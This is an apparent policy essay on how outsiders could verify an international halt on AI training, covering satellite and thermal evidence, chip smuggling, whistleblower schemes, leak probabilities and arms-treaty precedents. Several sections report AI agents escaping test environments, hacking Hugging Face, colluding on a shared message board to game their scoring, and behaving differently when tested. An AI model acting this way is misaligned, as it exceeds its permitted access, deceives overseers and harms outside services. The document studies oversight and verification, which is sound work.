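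In Memphis, a nonprofit used an aircraft and a thermal camera to contradict an official statement about what a data centre was doing. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to police an AI halt, because the same method could expose a company that falsely claimed to have switched a site off. It worked so well in Memphis because the alleged offence was running turbines without a permit, and a hot turbine is close to direct evidence of that. A halt would forbid a kind of calculation, but heat shows only that the chips are using electricity, not what they are calculating.

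Better power measurements would not necessarily solve this. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that if a state was trying to deceive inspectors, it would be difficult for them to tell from power consumption what chips are doing, even with sensors inside the building. A thermal camera outside the building is cruder still, and it is less useful at sites that take all their power from the grid and have no turbines to photograph.

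In Italy, government agencies that used Hacking Team's spyware lobbied to lift restrictions on its exports. A state that depended on an AI company might defend it in the same way during a halt. Outsiders might then find a suspicious site but face a responsible government that was unwilling to investigate.

### Chips that cross borders

Chips are easier to trace than calculations because they are physical goods made by a few manufacturers. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, so researchers, reporters and prosecutors have had some practice finding smuggled ones.

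Investigators of chip smuggling have worked mainly from commercial records. In July 2025 the *Financial Times* used sales contracts, company filings and interviews to estimate that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. That December, American prosecutors announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a smuggling case involving at least $160 million worth of chips that the defendants and others had exported or tried to export.

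Estimates of the total are much less certain. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and were connected in one place, they could do 10^26 FLOP of training in about three weeks. But the chips probably went to many buyers. The investigations are good evidence that restricted chips were sold and that China gained computing capacity, but a sales contract doesn't show which models the buyer trained.

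Scher and Thiergart would still rather track chips than search for secret data centres. They argue that the supply chain is narrow and that hidden sites may be hard to find. Developers are also getting better at spreading one training run over several sites, so no single building needs to be very large. But Scher and Thiergart's plan depends on inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras. Journalists can find a diverted shipment without such access, but they can't establish how many chips a country has in total, so they can't rule out a hidden stockpile.

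### How visibility depends on size

A run of 10^21 FLOP is tiny by current standards. In training, one H100 can do roughly 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so eight of them would finish in under four days:

8 × 4 × 10^14 = 3.2 × 10^15 FLOP per second

10^21 / (3.2 × 10^15) = 312,500 seconds, or about 3.6 days

Eight H100s fit in a single server and need about 12 kilowatts, allowing 1.5 kilowatts per chip for the chip itself, the rest of the server and cooling. That is roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car uses, and satellite images would not reveal the server.

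Leading developers don't usually publish how many chips they use for their largest runs or for how long. Meta did in 2024 for its Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion parameters, which took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP on up to 16,000 H100s. The capacity of an entire site can serve as an upper limit today. In a November 2025 text reposted in seattletacomatom's *AI data centers will need huge amounts of power* (2025), Epoch AI forecast that Colossus 2 would reach the equivalent of 1.4 million H100s in 2026.

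| Run | Total FLOP | H100s or equivalent | Time | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small experiment | 10^21 | 8 | Under 4 days | About 12 kilowatts |
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 16,000 | About 10 weeks | About 24 MW |
| All of Colossus 2 at its forecast size | About 4 × 10^27 | 1.4 million | 3 months | Over 1 GW |

The times in the table assume the same speed per chip for every row. The last row is a calculation of what xAI's site could do, and nobody outside the company knows whether it has ever used the whole site for a single run. The largest site that Epoch AI was tracking in May 2026 was Amazon's data centre for Anthropic in New Carlisle, with a capacity of 1.1 GW and a cost of $35 billion, according to Tech Jacks Solutions.

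The largest possible run is about four million times the size of the small experiment. Outsiders have a good chance of knowing that a site big enough for the largest runs exists, who built it and roughly how much computing it can do. They are much less likely to know about medium-sized sites. Epoch AI warns that many data centres below 100 MW could be missing from its map. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, a 100 MW site could run about 67,000 H100s, enough to repeat the Llama training in 16 or 17 days.

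Spreading a training run across several data centres makes each site smaller still. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, each data centre has 5,000 chips and needs about 7.5 MW, as much as many ordinary industrial buildings use. They expect that if an agreement banned large runs, anyone breaking it would choose such methods over one enormous building, so the sites that are easiest to find are the least likely places for a secret run. Better algorithms also reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability, so a halt with a fixed limit on computation would become harder to police as algorithms improved.

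For these reasons, specialists in verification don't rely much on satellites. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider how states could check the use of thousands of chips over several months. They propose security features inside the chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and evidence from people, including whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. They include satellite images and open sources only as less robust supplements.

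### If the halt also covers research

A halt that covered only large training runs would leave developers free to look for better algorithms, which could make the next run cheaper or the next model more capable. The draft agreement that Scher analyses would therefore also restrict some research. Outsiders would find the research restrictions far harder to check than the halt on training runs.

Scher cites a 2025 study in which Barnett estimated the computing capacity used to develop the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. About half of the innovations needed less than the equivalent of eight H100 chips, or around 10^21 FLOP of total computation. Scher calls a cluster of that size "effectively undetectable". He knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters in the world, though he did not analyse the question in detail.

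The finding doesn't mean that someone with eight chips could do half of all frontier research. The innovations came from teams that already knew a great deal, and the other half needed more computing. An idea that works in a small experiment may also fail in a large model. Scher cites Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the benefit of several of the most important innovations depended on the scale of training. A secret laboratory might therefore develop ideas unnoticed but need larger, more visible runs to find out which ones worked.

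Scher says nobody has publicly established how far a shortage of computing capacity holds back frontier research, so the size those runs would need to be is uncertain. He also expects AI systems to do more of the research themselves. A project that once needed dozens of scarce experts might then need only chips and a copy of a capable model. It would place fewer job advertisements and employ fewer people who might leak information.

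Most of the effect of a research ban might come from the law itself. Scher informally guesses that if governments made the work a crime, total effort would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, because most people and investors obey the law, though he calls the figure speculative. If it is roughly right, outside investigators would be looking for a small group, disproportionately made up of people with a strong reason to hide.

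Some researchers who objected to the ban on principle might break it openly, posting their results online or organising events. A paper describing a banned experiment would be better evidence of a breach than any photograph of a data centre, provided the experiment took place after the ban began. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already collects scientific literature to help check on nuclear activities, and a university group could do the same for AI with little more than an internet connection. This method would miss a disciplined government project that published nothing.

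Outsiders could also test new models. If a halt was working, the models on sale should stop getting much better. If a company declared that it had done no large training runs since the halt, then released a model that solved far more problems than its last one, it would need to explain the improvement. The explanation might be innocent, such as better software tools around the old model or more computation for each answer.

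Scher thinks such a test could show only that further investigation is needed, because researchers are still bad at predicting what a given amount of training will produce. Some newer models also behave differently when a situation looks like a test, so a low score may not reflect what the model can do. Like the search for publications, the method works only if the developer lets someone see the result. Neither would expose a model that a government trained for its intelligence service and kept in one building.

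### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI voluntarily paused some of its training twice in 2026. The pauses are a useful test of what outsiders could confirm.

The first followed an incident in July, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing well. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that work on products for customers also continued.

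The second pause began after another escape. On 20 September, an AI agent in an OpenAI training run was supposed to have only a stored copy of the web, but it got through a gap in the company's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's report that it had stopped that run and "subsequently decided" to pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models. The company also paused their use with software tools.

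According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the pause ended on 1 October. Three weeks later, on 23 October, Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that training had resumed.

| What OpenAI said | Could outsiders check it? |
|---|---|
| Its models hacked Hugging Face in July | Yes, Hugging Face could examine its own systems |
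| It paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks | No |
| Its largest planned run was on hold in August | No |
| An agent reached a public chatbot on 20 September | Possibly, if the chatbot's operator had kept logs |
| It paused training of its most capable models until 1 October | No |

Outsiders had some chance of checking only the two claims in which OpenAI's models reached somebody else's computers. In those cases, as with spyware, another party had its own records. But those records could show only that an agent had got in, not whether OpenAI stopped training afterwards.

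Satellite images would not have shown whether OpenAI was keeping its word, because a data centre in Texas could have looked equally busy either way. In August the company had paused one type of training on some of its models, but it had plenty of other work for the chips. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI was so short of computing capacity that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 Pro plan.

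None of this suggests that OpenAI lied. It described embarrassing failures in some detail and said the extra security had caused great cost and delay. But the records that would prove the pauses, such as lists of the jobs running on each group of chips, are inside the company, where only employees or an invited evaluator such as METR might see them.

Rival companies would have had the same difficulty. Siddiqui also reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with other AI companies. If the companies had agreed to pause on the same terms as OpenAI's own pauses, each would have had to trust the others' announcements. Promises to shut down whole buildings would have been easier to check, because a thermal camera can at least show that a supposedly idle site is still hot.

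## Insiders, leaks and invited investigators at AI companies

Someone who worked on a forbidden training run would know what the chips were calculating and who had approved the run, neither of which a thermal camera could show. Inside information has mattered in spyware cases too, as when Hacking Team's invoices proved its sale to Sudan. But spyware researchers can often build a good case from a victim's phone before anything leaks. Investigators of a halt breach would have no such phone to examine, so they would need the developer's own records. Either an employee would have to reveal them or the developer would have to let an investigator in.

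### Who would know about a breach

Baker and colleagues list the people who would know about different kinds of breach. If a company secretly used a declared data centre for a forbidden run, those people would include the researchers doing the work, the executives or officials who ordered it, and the staff who manage the computers. If a state built a secret data centre, builders, guards, chip suppliers and accountants might know too. Avoiding one kind of detection can also create more witnesses. For example, a state could hide a data centre from satellites by putting it underwater, but it might need help from one of the few companies that have built underwater data centres.

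Most of these people would know only part of the story. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out the draft agreement that Scher's work on verification builds on. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. At 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second for each chip, 1,000 H100s would reach that limit in about a month:

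10^24 / (1,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

An engineer with a log showing that one training job had used 1,000 of these chips for six weeks would therefore have strong evidence of a breach. The draft also forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, together outside a monitored facility. More people could provide useful reports about breaches of this rule, because it concerns only where chips are kept. For example, an electrician who had seen racks of chips in an undeclared building could report them without knowing anything about training.

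Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways of detecting covert projects. Baker and colleagues think that a whistleblower programme could be ready sooner than most technical methods, but that its effectiveness would depend on how many people were involved and how loyal they were.

### Proposed reporting schemes

Scher wants secure channels, some of them anonymous, for reporting secret AI projects. He would model rewards on the whistleblower programme run by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. The programme pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the sanctions collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests guaranteeing asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Without this guarantee, a researcher might stay silent about a government project because relatives would still be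 within that government's reach.

The SEC's scheme would be hard to copy in a treaty. The SEC funds its rewards with money collected from offenders, but a government that broke a halt might never pay a fine, so the treaty's members would probably need to set up a fund. The reward would also have to be large enough to make up for what the employee stood to lose, which at a successful AI company could include very valuable shares. Large rewards may attract false accusations, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only after someone has independently confirmed the claim.

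Baker and colleagues also doubt that an encrypted website would protect everyone. Tools such as Tor hide internet traffic, but they don't help someone whose employer has tampered with their computer or pointed a camera at their desk. They therefore propose that inspectors keep a secure office near the developer's. The developer would have to send relevant employees there regularly, for visits of equal length, so that a visit would not mark anyone as an informer. Inspectors could use publication records and social media to check that the company was sending the right people. If it sent impostors, one of them might reveal the deception.

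An employee may also have evidence of a breach without realising it. An engineer might know that 5,000 chips ran a training job in March, but not that the company had told inspectors those chips were serving customers. At the secure office, the engineer could read the company's declarations on a computer that both sides guarded but neither could observe. A cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if the file does, would show that inspectors had received the same declarations. The engineer would only need to report a mismatch, not hand over models, data or code.

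This arrangement needs the developer's cooperation, and a state that meant to cheat could try to keep the real project's staff off the list. Baker and colleagues concede that a determined effort to choose loyal people and tell each of them very little might defeat even good incentives. Scher suggests a simpler measure, in which at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that no banned research is under way. He thinks it would fail against a highly competent adversary but would force a less careful company to find five people willing to lie.

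### Protection in California and the EU

Some AI employees already have legal protection as whistleblowers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the largest models from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation of the law or a serious danger to the public. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive of 2019 has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

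| | Proposals for a halt | California's SB 53 | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Potentially anyone who knows of a breach | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Employees, contractors, former staff, suppliers' workers and others |
| Where to report | Secure international channel, possibly in person | State attorney general, federal authorities or inside the company | Inside the company, national authorities or the EU's AI Office |
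| Financial reward | A share of sanctions | None | None |
| Asylum | Yes, including family | No | No |

SB 53 defines protected employees narrowly. An engineer who runs training jobs but has no responsibility for safety might not qualify, although California's general employment law also protects people who report illegal conduct to the authorities. The EU's rules cover more people and require an employer who punishes a whistleblower to prove that it acted for another reason.

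Neither law bans large training runs, so an employee who reported one today might be reporting something legal. These protections would be of little use until a halt became part of national law. Even then, they would do little for an employee of a secret government laboratory in a country that had no such law.

### How likely is somebody to talk?

A simple model gives a rough idea of how secrecy depends on the size of a project:

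P = 1 − exp(−p × n × t)

P is the probability of at least one disclosure, p is each person's yearly chance of disclosing the secret, n is the number of people who know it, and t is the time in years. The expected number of disclosures is p × n × t, and the chance of none is exp(−p × n × t). The model assumes that everyone is equally likely to talk and that nobody's decision affects anyone else's.

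If p is 0.001, so that one person in a thousand talks each year, a secret known to 1,000 people has a 63 per cent chance of getting out within a year. With 50 people the chance is only 5 per cent, and it would take almost 14 years to reach 50 per cent. If 1,000 people worked on a training run that lasted three months, the chance of a disclosure before it finished would be 22 per cent.

The result depends heavily on p, which nobody has measured well. The best-known attempt is by Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, who wanted to test claims such as that NASA faked the moon landings. He estimated p from three secrets that insiders had exposed:

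- **PRISM**, the US National Security Agency's (NSA's) internet surveillance programme, which Edward Snowden revealed in 2013.
- **The Tuskegee experiment**, in which American health officials withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis.
- **The FBI forensics scandal**, in which the bureau's experts gave misleading scientific evidence in criminal trials.

Grimes assumed that by the time each secret came out, the chance of exposure had reached at least 50 per cent. For PRISM he counted 30,000 people over six years, which gives a p of about 4 in a million. For the FBI he counted 500 people over six years, which gives about 250 in a million. The illustrative figure of 0.001, or 1,000 in a million, is four times his highest estimate and more than 200 times his lowest.

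Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes's sample is biased because it can't include secrets that have never come out. Nobody knows how many of those there are. If ten programmes stayed hidden for every one exposed, a p calculated only from the exposed ones would be much too high. Grimes concedes that this might be a problem but thinks his other assumptions make up for it.

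One of those assumptions has the opposite effect and makes p too low, as Hagen also notes. Grimes counted the NSA's entire staff, most of whom presumably knew nothing about PRISM. For the FBI he used the whole forensic workforce, although only 28 analysts specialised in the hair comparisons at the centre of the scandal. If only those 28 knew, p would be about 0.0044, 18 times his figure. Without data on secrets that stayed hidden, we can't tell which error is larger.

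| Assumed value of p | 1,000 people | 287 people | 50 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000041 (Grimes's PRISM estimate) | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| 0.000245 (Grimes's FBI estimate) | 22% | 7% | 1% |
| 0.001 (illustration) | 63% | 25% | 5% |
| 0.0044 (FBI, if only 28 people knew) | 99% | 72% | 20% |

The table gives the chance of a disclosure within one year, calculated with the simple formula. The middle column is the number of contributors that OpenAI listed for GPT-4.

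Grimes's own formula gives a 47 per cent chance of a leak in the first year, rather than 63, for 1,000 people at a p of 0.001. The magazine Little Atoms reported that several statisticians thought his mathematics was wrong. One mistake is using the probability of a leak in a given year where the formula needs the expected number of leaks. A probability can't exceed 1, so his model never gives more than a 63 per cent chance in the first year, even if a million people know. For small groups the two formulas give almost the same answer.

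Small groups are the main worry under a halt. Ross (2022) points out in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that people's inability to keep quiet doesn't rule out a small conspiracy that never needs new members. An organisation can also choose its members. A government would expect 50 people with long careers in secret work to be much less likely to leak than 50 engineers hired from a technology company.

Disclosing a secret may also fail to expose it. Frederic Whitehurst, who revealed the FBI's bad science, wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors between 1992 and 1997, and they ignored him. The Tuskegee doctors had published their work in medical journals. In both cases, people who could have acted had the information years before the public took notice. The model assumes that every disclosure ends the secret, so it may overstate the chance that a halt's members would learn of a breach and believe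 it.

### When AI does the research

Large AI projects have so far needed many people. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in three technical reports and found 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. The companies defined "contributor" differently, and the lists probably leave out data centre workers and suppliers. But some of the people listed may have known little about the project as a whole.

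Scher expects research to be automated, which could make n much smaller. If a project shrank from 1,000 people to 50, each person would have to be 20 times as likely to talk for the chance of a leak to stay at 63 per cent. A reward seems very unlikely to have that effect, especially on people chosen for their loyalty.

Some people would still be needed to order the project, pay for it and repair the machines, and Baker and colleagues expect that humans would still supervise important uses of AI. They add that an agreement could require developers to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with a breach and to report it. A cheating state could train a model without this behaviour, but the people who trained it would be potential whistleblowers.

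The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gives some reason to doubt that AI systems would report each other without such training. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents found a shared message board and used it to plan the attack. METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, looked at 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began. More than 90 per cent quickly joined in, although they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their assigned tasks. Part of their reasoning was a general inclination to help their "peers".

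### What has leaked so far

Leaks have already revealed unreleased models. According to information leaked in 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview belonged to a new tier called Capybara, which was larger and more capable than the company's Opus models. The leak was good evidence that Anthropic had trained a larger model, and the company published a full technical account of it that April. The leak did not establish how much computation the training had used. One analyst later suggested around 10^27 FLOP, based on Anthropic's overall computing supply, but called the figure speculation.

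Such a rough estimate might be enough to show that the run exceeded the draft agreement's limit of 10^24 FLOP. Even if the estimate were 100 times too high, the run would still be ten times over the limit. It would be harder to establish when the training took place. A company accused of breaking a halt could say that it had trained the model beforehand and only released it later. A leaked product description would not settle the matter, but a dated log of training jobs might.

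Claims about hidden computing have been harder to confirm. In December 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese company DeepSeek was developing its next model on smuggled Nvidia chips. Nvidia said it had seen nothing to substantiate this kind of smuggling. Two months later an unnamed American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained a model on banned chips, but would not explain how the government knew. The second report makes the first more believable, unless both relied on the same source. Neither report included documents that outsiders could examine.

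During a halt, publishing leaked documents could do harm. If an engineer posted code to prove that a laboratory had invented a forbidden training method, other laboratories could copy the method. A whistleblower with that kind of evidence would need a recipient who could check it and keep it secret, so the public might hear only the recipient's conclusion.

### Accusations based on public documents

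Campaigners without inside information have also accused AI companies of breaking their word. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, saying that Google DeepMind had broken an international safety pledge. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March without publishing details of its safety tests at the same time. The company told *TIME* that it was fulfilling its public commitments. The dates were public, so the dispute was about what the pledge required.

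In February 2026 the Midas Project, an American watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. OpenAI had classed its new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as highly capable at cyberattacks. The group said that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards to keep such a model from acting against its developers' intentions, and that OpenAI had not applied them. OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied with the law. It interpreted the framework as requiring the safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and its tests suggested that this model could not.

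The Midas Project found the apparent breach by comparing OpenAI's framework with what the company had published about the model. Such comparisons cost very little, and more small groups could make them. But they work only when a company publishes both a promise and an account of what it did. A halt with a numerical limit would make the promise harder to dispute, but a developer that secretly exceeded the limit would be very unlikely to publish a report on the resulting model.

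### Investigators whom the company lets in

An invited investigator can see records that outsiders can't, on terms the company accepts. METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack is the most detailed example so far. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August 2026. They received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

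The investigators learned things that Hugging Face could not have learned from its own logs. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had communicated through the board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents were mainly trying to find out how an automated system would score their tasks, so that they could cheat. Most were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had not intended to release. To test how complete their data was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that their transcripts covered agents responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board.

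The terms limited what METR could find:

| Part of the inquiry | Terms |
|---|---|
| Period | OpenAI chose 26 June to 13 July 2026 |
| Questions | Seven agreed in advance, one of them added at OpenAI's request |
| Data | OpenAI supplied it; METR could ask for more but could not search OpenAI's systems |
| Main model involved | METR could not run it |
| Publication | OpenAI could remove any non-public information |
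| Money | No fee, but about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models |

The agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach and how the behaviour had arisen in training, but OpenAI allowed METR to describe the terms and to state publicly whether it had removed anything important. When METR pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied more data. A company trying to hide something would probably have been less helpful.

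METR also relied on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for much of the analysis because the transcripts were too long for three people to read. The same model accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. The investigators found no case of it lying to them but could not rule it out. They also knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders, and they acknowledge that this influenced some of the wording and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

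The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months and would need to trace the behaviour back to particular training runs. One critic of the August arrangement wanted investigators to be as independent as the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, with a law to compel unwilling companies to cooperate. Having a legal right to investigate, rather than an invitation, would matter even more for a halt. OpenAI asked METR to explain a known attack, but an investigator checking a halt would have to show that no forbidden run had happened anywhere in the company, which would require access to the records of every large group of chips.

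METR has worked with Anthropic for longer. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the company's argument that its models posed very little risk of autonomously contributing to a catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts. METR thought the exercise came closer than earlier ones to the scrutiny it wanted, but warned that its methods would not hold up if a developer tried to game the review.

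Invited reviewers can still disagree with their host. In March 2026 METR (2026) published its review of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and described what Anthropic had removed from the public version. Two months later, METR (2026) concluded that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its claims about the risks of automated AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report depended substantially on evidence that was not public. METR had seen some of this evidence but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

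In November 2026 METR published its own estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using internal data, it found that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had been between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the increase to AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up too.

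That is a plausible reason, but readers can't repeat the analysis, just as they can't check the Citizen Lab's private server fingerprints. Another government is unlikely to accept such an analysis as proof that an American company was obeying a halt, and would probably want its own experts to see the evidence.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Invited investigators also need employees to feel free to talk to them. On 9 October 2026, six weeks after METR published its inquiry, OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press gives both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or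 speaking out".

The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

The public statements don't show what information the researchers shared or which rule OpenAI thinks they broke. The two accounts could both be partly true, because a company can enforce a genuine confidentiality rule against conversations that its employees believed were part of their work. Even if OpenAI acted properly, colleagues who are unsure what they are allowed to share may tell the next investigator less.

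SB 53 might not reassure employees, because it protects reports to the authorities and to certain people inside the company, but not reports to METR. Baker and colleagues propose that developers and inspectors agree in advance on what employees may disclose, including general descriptions of a suspected breach and enough detail to investigate it. Employees could then know before a conversation whether it was allowed.

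## How outside evidence has worked in arms treaties

An employee who tells an inspector about an undeclared training run has reported a suspicious fact, but it may not be a breach. The run might have stayed below the limit, or finished before the halt began. Before anyone can establish that a government broke an agreement, someone has to raise the matter formally, the accused has to answer, and some authority has to judge the answer. Agreements differ in who does each of these things:

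| Agreement | Who can raise a concern | Who answers | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Any member state | The accused state, at a meeting of members | The members by consensus, or the UN Security Council |
| Mine Ban Treaty (1997) | Any member state | The accused state | A meeting of the members |
| Nuclear safeguards | The IAEA, using information from any source | The inspected state | The IAEA's Board of Governors, then the Security Council |
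| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Any member state | The accused state, within 10 days | The treaty's Executive Council |
| Draft AI halt agreement (2025) | Any member state | The accused state, within 5 days | An Executive Council led by the United States and China |

Under the biological, chemical and landmine treaties, a journalist or laboratory with evidence has to persuade a government to take it up.

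### The anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk

The Biological Weapons Convention bans germ weapons but allows defensive research, and it has no inspectors. In April and May 1979, at least 68 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city closed to foreigners. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) uses declassified American documents to trace how the news got out. In October 1979, a small Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt with links to Soviet émigrés printed a short, unconfirmed report of a germ accident. The report led American analysts to look closely for the first time at satellite images and intercepted signals that the United States had held since the spring. They noticed roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site called Compound 19.

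The Soviet government said the victims had eaten contaminated meat, and it refused to let investigators visit. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, to review its evidence. He was not convinced, because much of it came second-hand from Soviet doctors and an American professor who had been living in the city had noticed nothing unusual. In 1989 Meselson told the US Senate that the evidence supported the Soviet account.

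Meselson had some reason to distrust the intelligence agencies. In the same years, the US government accused Soviet allies of using a poison called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, and investigations he took part in helped show that the charge was unsubstantiated. But the agencies were right about Sverdlovsk, and he was wrong. Without access to the city, an expert had to choose between the account of the US government, which wanted to accuse the Soviet Union, and that of the Soviet government, which wanted to deny the charge.

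The Soviet Union collapsed at the end of 1991. Boris Yeltsin, the new Russian president, had run the Communist Party in the Sverdlovsk region at the time of the deaths. In February 1992 he told President George Bush privately that the outbreak had come from an accident at a biological weapons facility, and in May he said so publicly. Meselson's team finally reached the city that June and returned in August 1993.

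For *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) had to work without the hospital records, which the KGB had confiscated. They checked a government list of 68 dead, drawn up to compensate the families, against gravestones and pathologists' notes. They also interviewed relatives and friends to find out where the victims had spent their days. Of the 66 patients they could map, 60 had lived or worked in a narrow strip about 4 kilometres long, from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city.

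Some of the men who fell ill lived and worked outside the strip, but five of them had attended army reserve classes beside Compound 19 that started on Monday 2 April. Airport weather records showed that Monday was the only day between the start of the classes and the first illness when the wind blew along the strip. Sheep and cattle had died of anthrax in six villages further along the same line, one of them 50 kilometres away. Contaminated meat was very unlikely to have caused cases in a straight line downwind.

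The study appeared in November 1994, fifteen years after the Frankfurt newspaper's first report. It established the cause of the deaths but did not establish that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty. Meselson's team thought that less than a gram of spores might have escaped, an amount that defensive research could explain, while American experts thought that pounds had escaped. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthrax Deaths Tied to Soviet Lab* (1994) therefore reported only that the finding "raises possibility" of a violation.

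Insiders supplied the missing evidence about what the site was for. Ken Alibek, a defector and former deputy director of the Soviet germ weapons organisation Biopreparat, said that Compound 19 produced anthrax on an industrial scale. Other people from the programme explained that maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter. A Russian general was still denying the whole story in 1998.

While the argument went on, the Soviet Union built a replacement plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan that could produce an estimated 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days. The United States learned the plant's full extent only after an American team visited in 1995. American accusations about Sverdlovsk had been broadly correct since 1980, but they had not stopped the programme.

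### A false accusation under the same treaty

A state that suspects a breach of the Biological Weapons Convention can call a formal meeting of the members, which must take place within 60 days. Any member can also complain to the Security Council (Zanders 2022, *Treaties are like Roses*). Before 2022 the members had held only one such meeting, over a Cuban allegation.

Russia called the next meeting, accusing the United States and Ukraine of illegal work in Ukrainian laboratories. Both governments replied at the meeting in Geneva in September 2022, which ended without consensus (UN News, 2022), although a large majority of the participating states rejected the accusations (The Trench, *Russia's apoplexy over biological research*). Russia then asked the Security Council for an investigation. Lentzos, in *Biological weapon allegations*, calls the request unprecedented and reports that Council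 members found Russia's evidence unconvincing and voted the request down.

When a meeting decides by consensus, the accuser can stop it from clearing an innocent state, and a guilty state can stop it from finding a breach. The Security Council doesn't solve this, because its permanent members can veto resolutions. The Soviet Union could have vetoed an inquiry into Sverdlovsk in the 1980s, and the United States could have vetoed one into the accusations against it in 2022.

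### Landmines

The Mine Ban Treaty has no standing inspectorate. To fill part of that gap, the International Campaign to Ban Landmines set up Landmine Monitor in June 1998, six months after the treaty opened for signature, to record whether states were keeping to it. *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) calls this the treaty's "de facto monitoring regime" but stresses that it is not a formal inspection regime.

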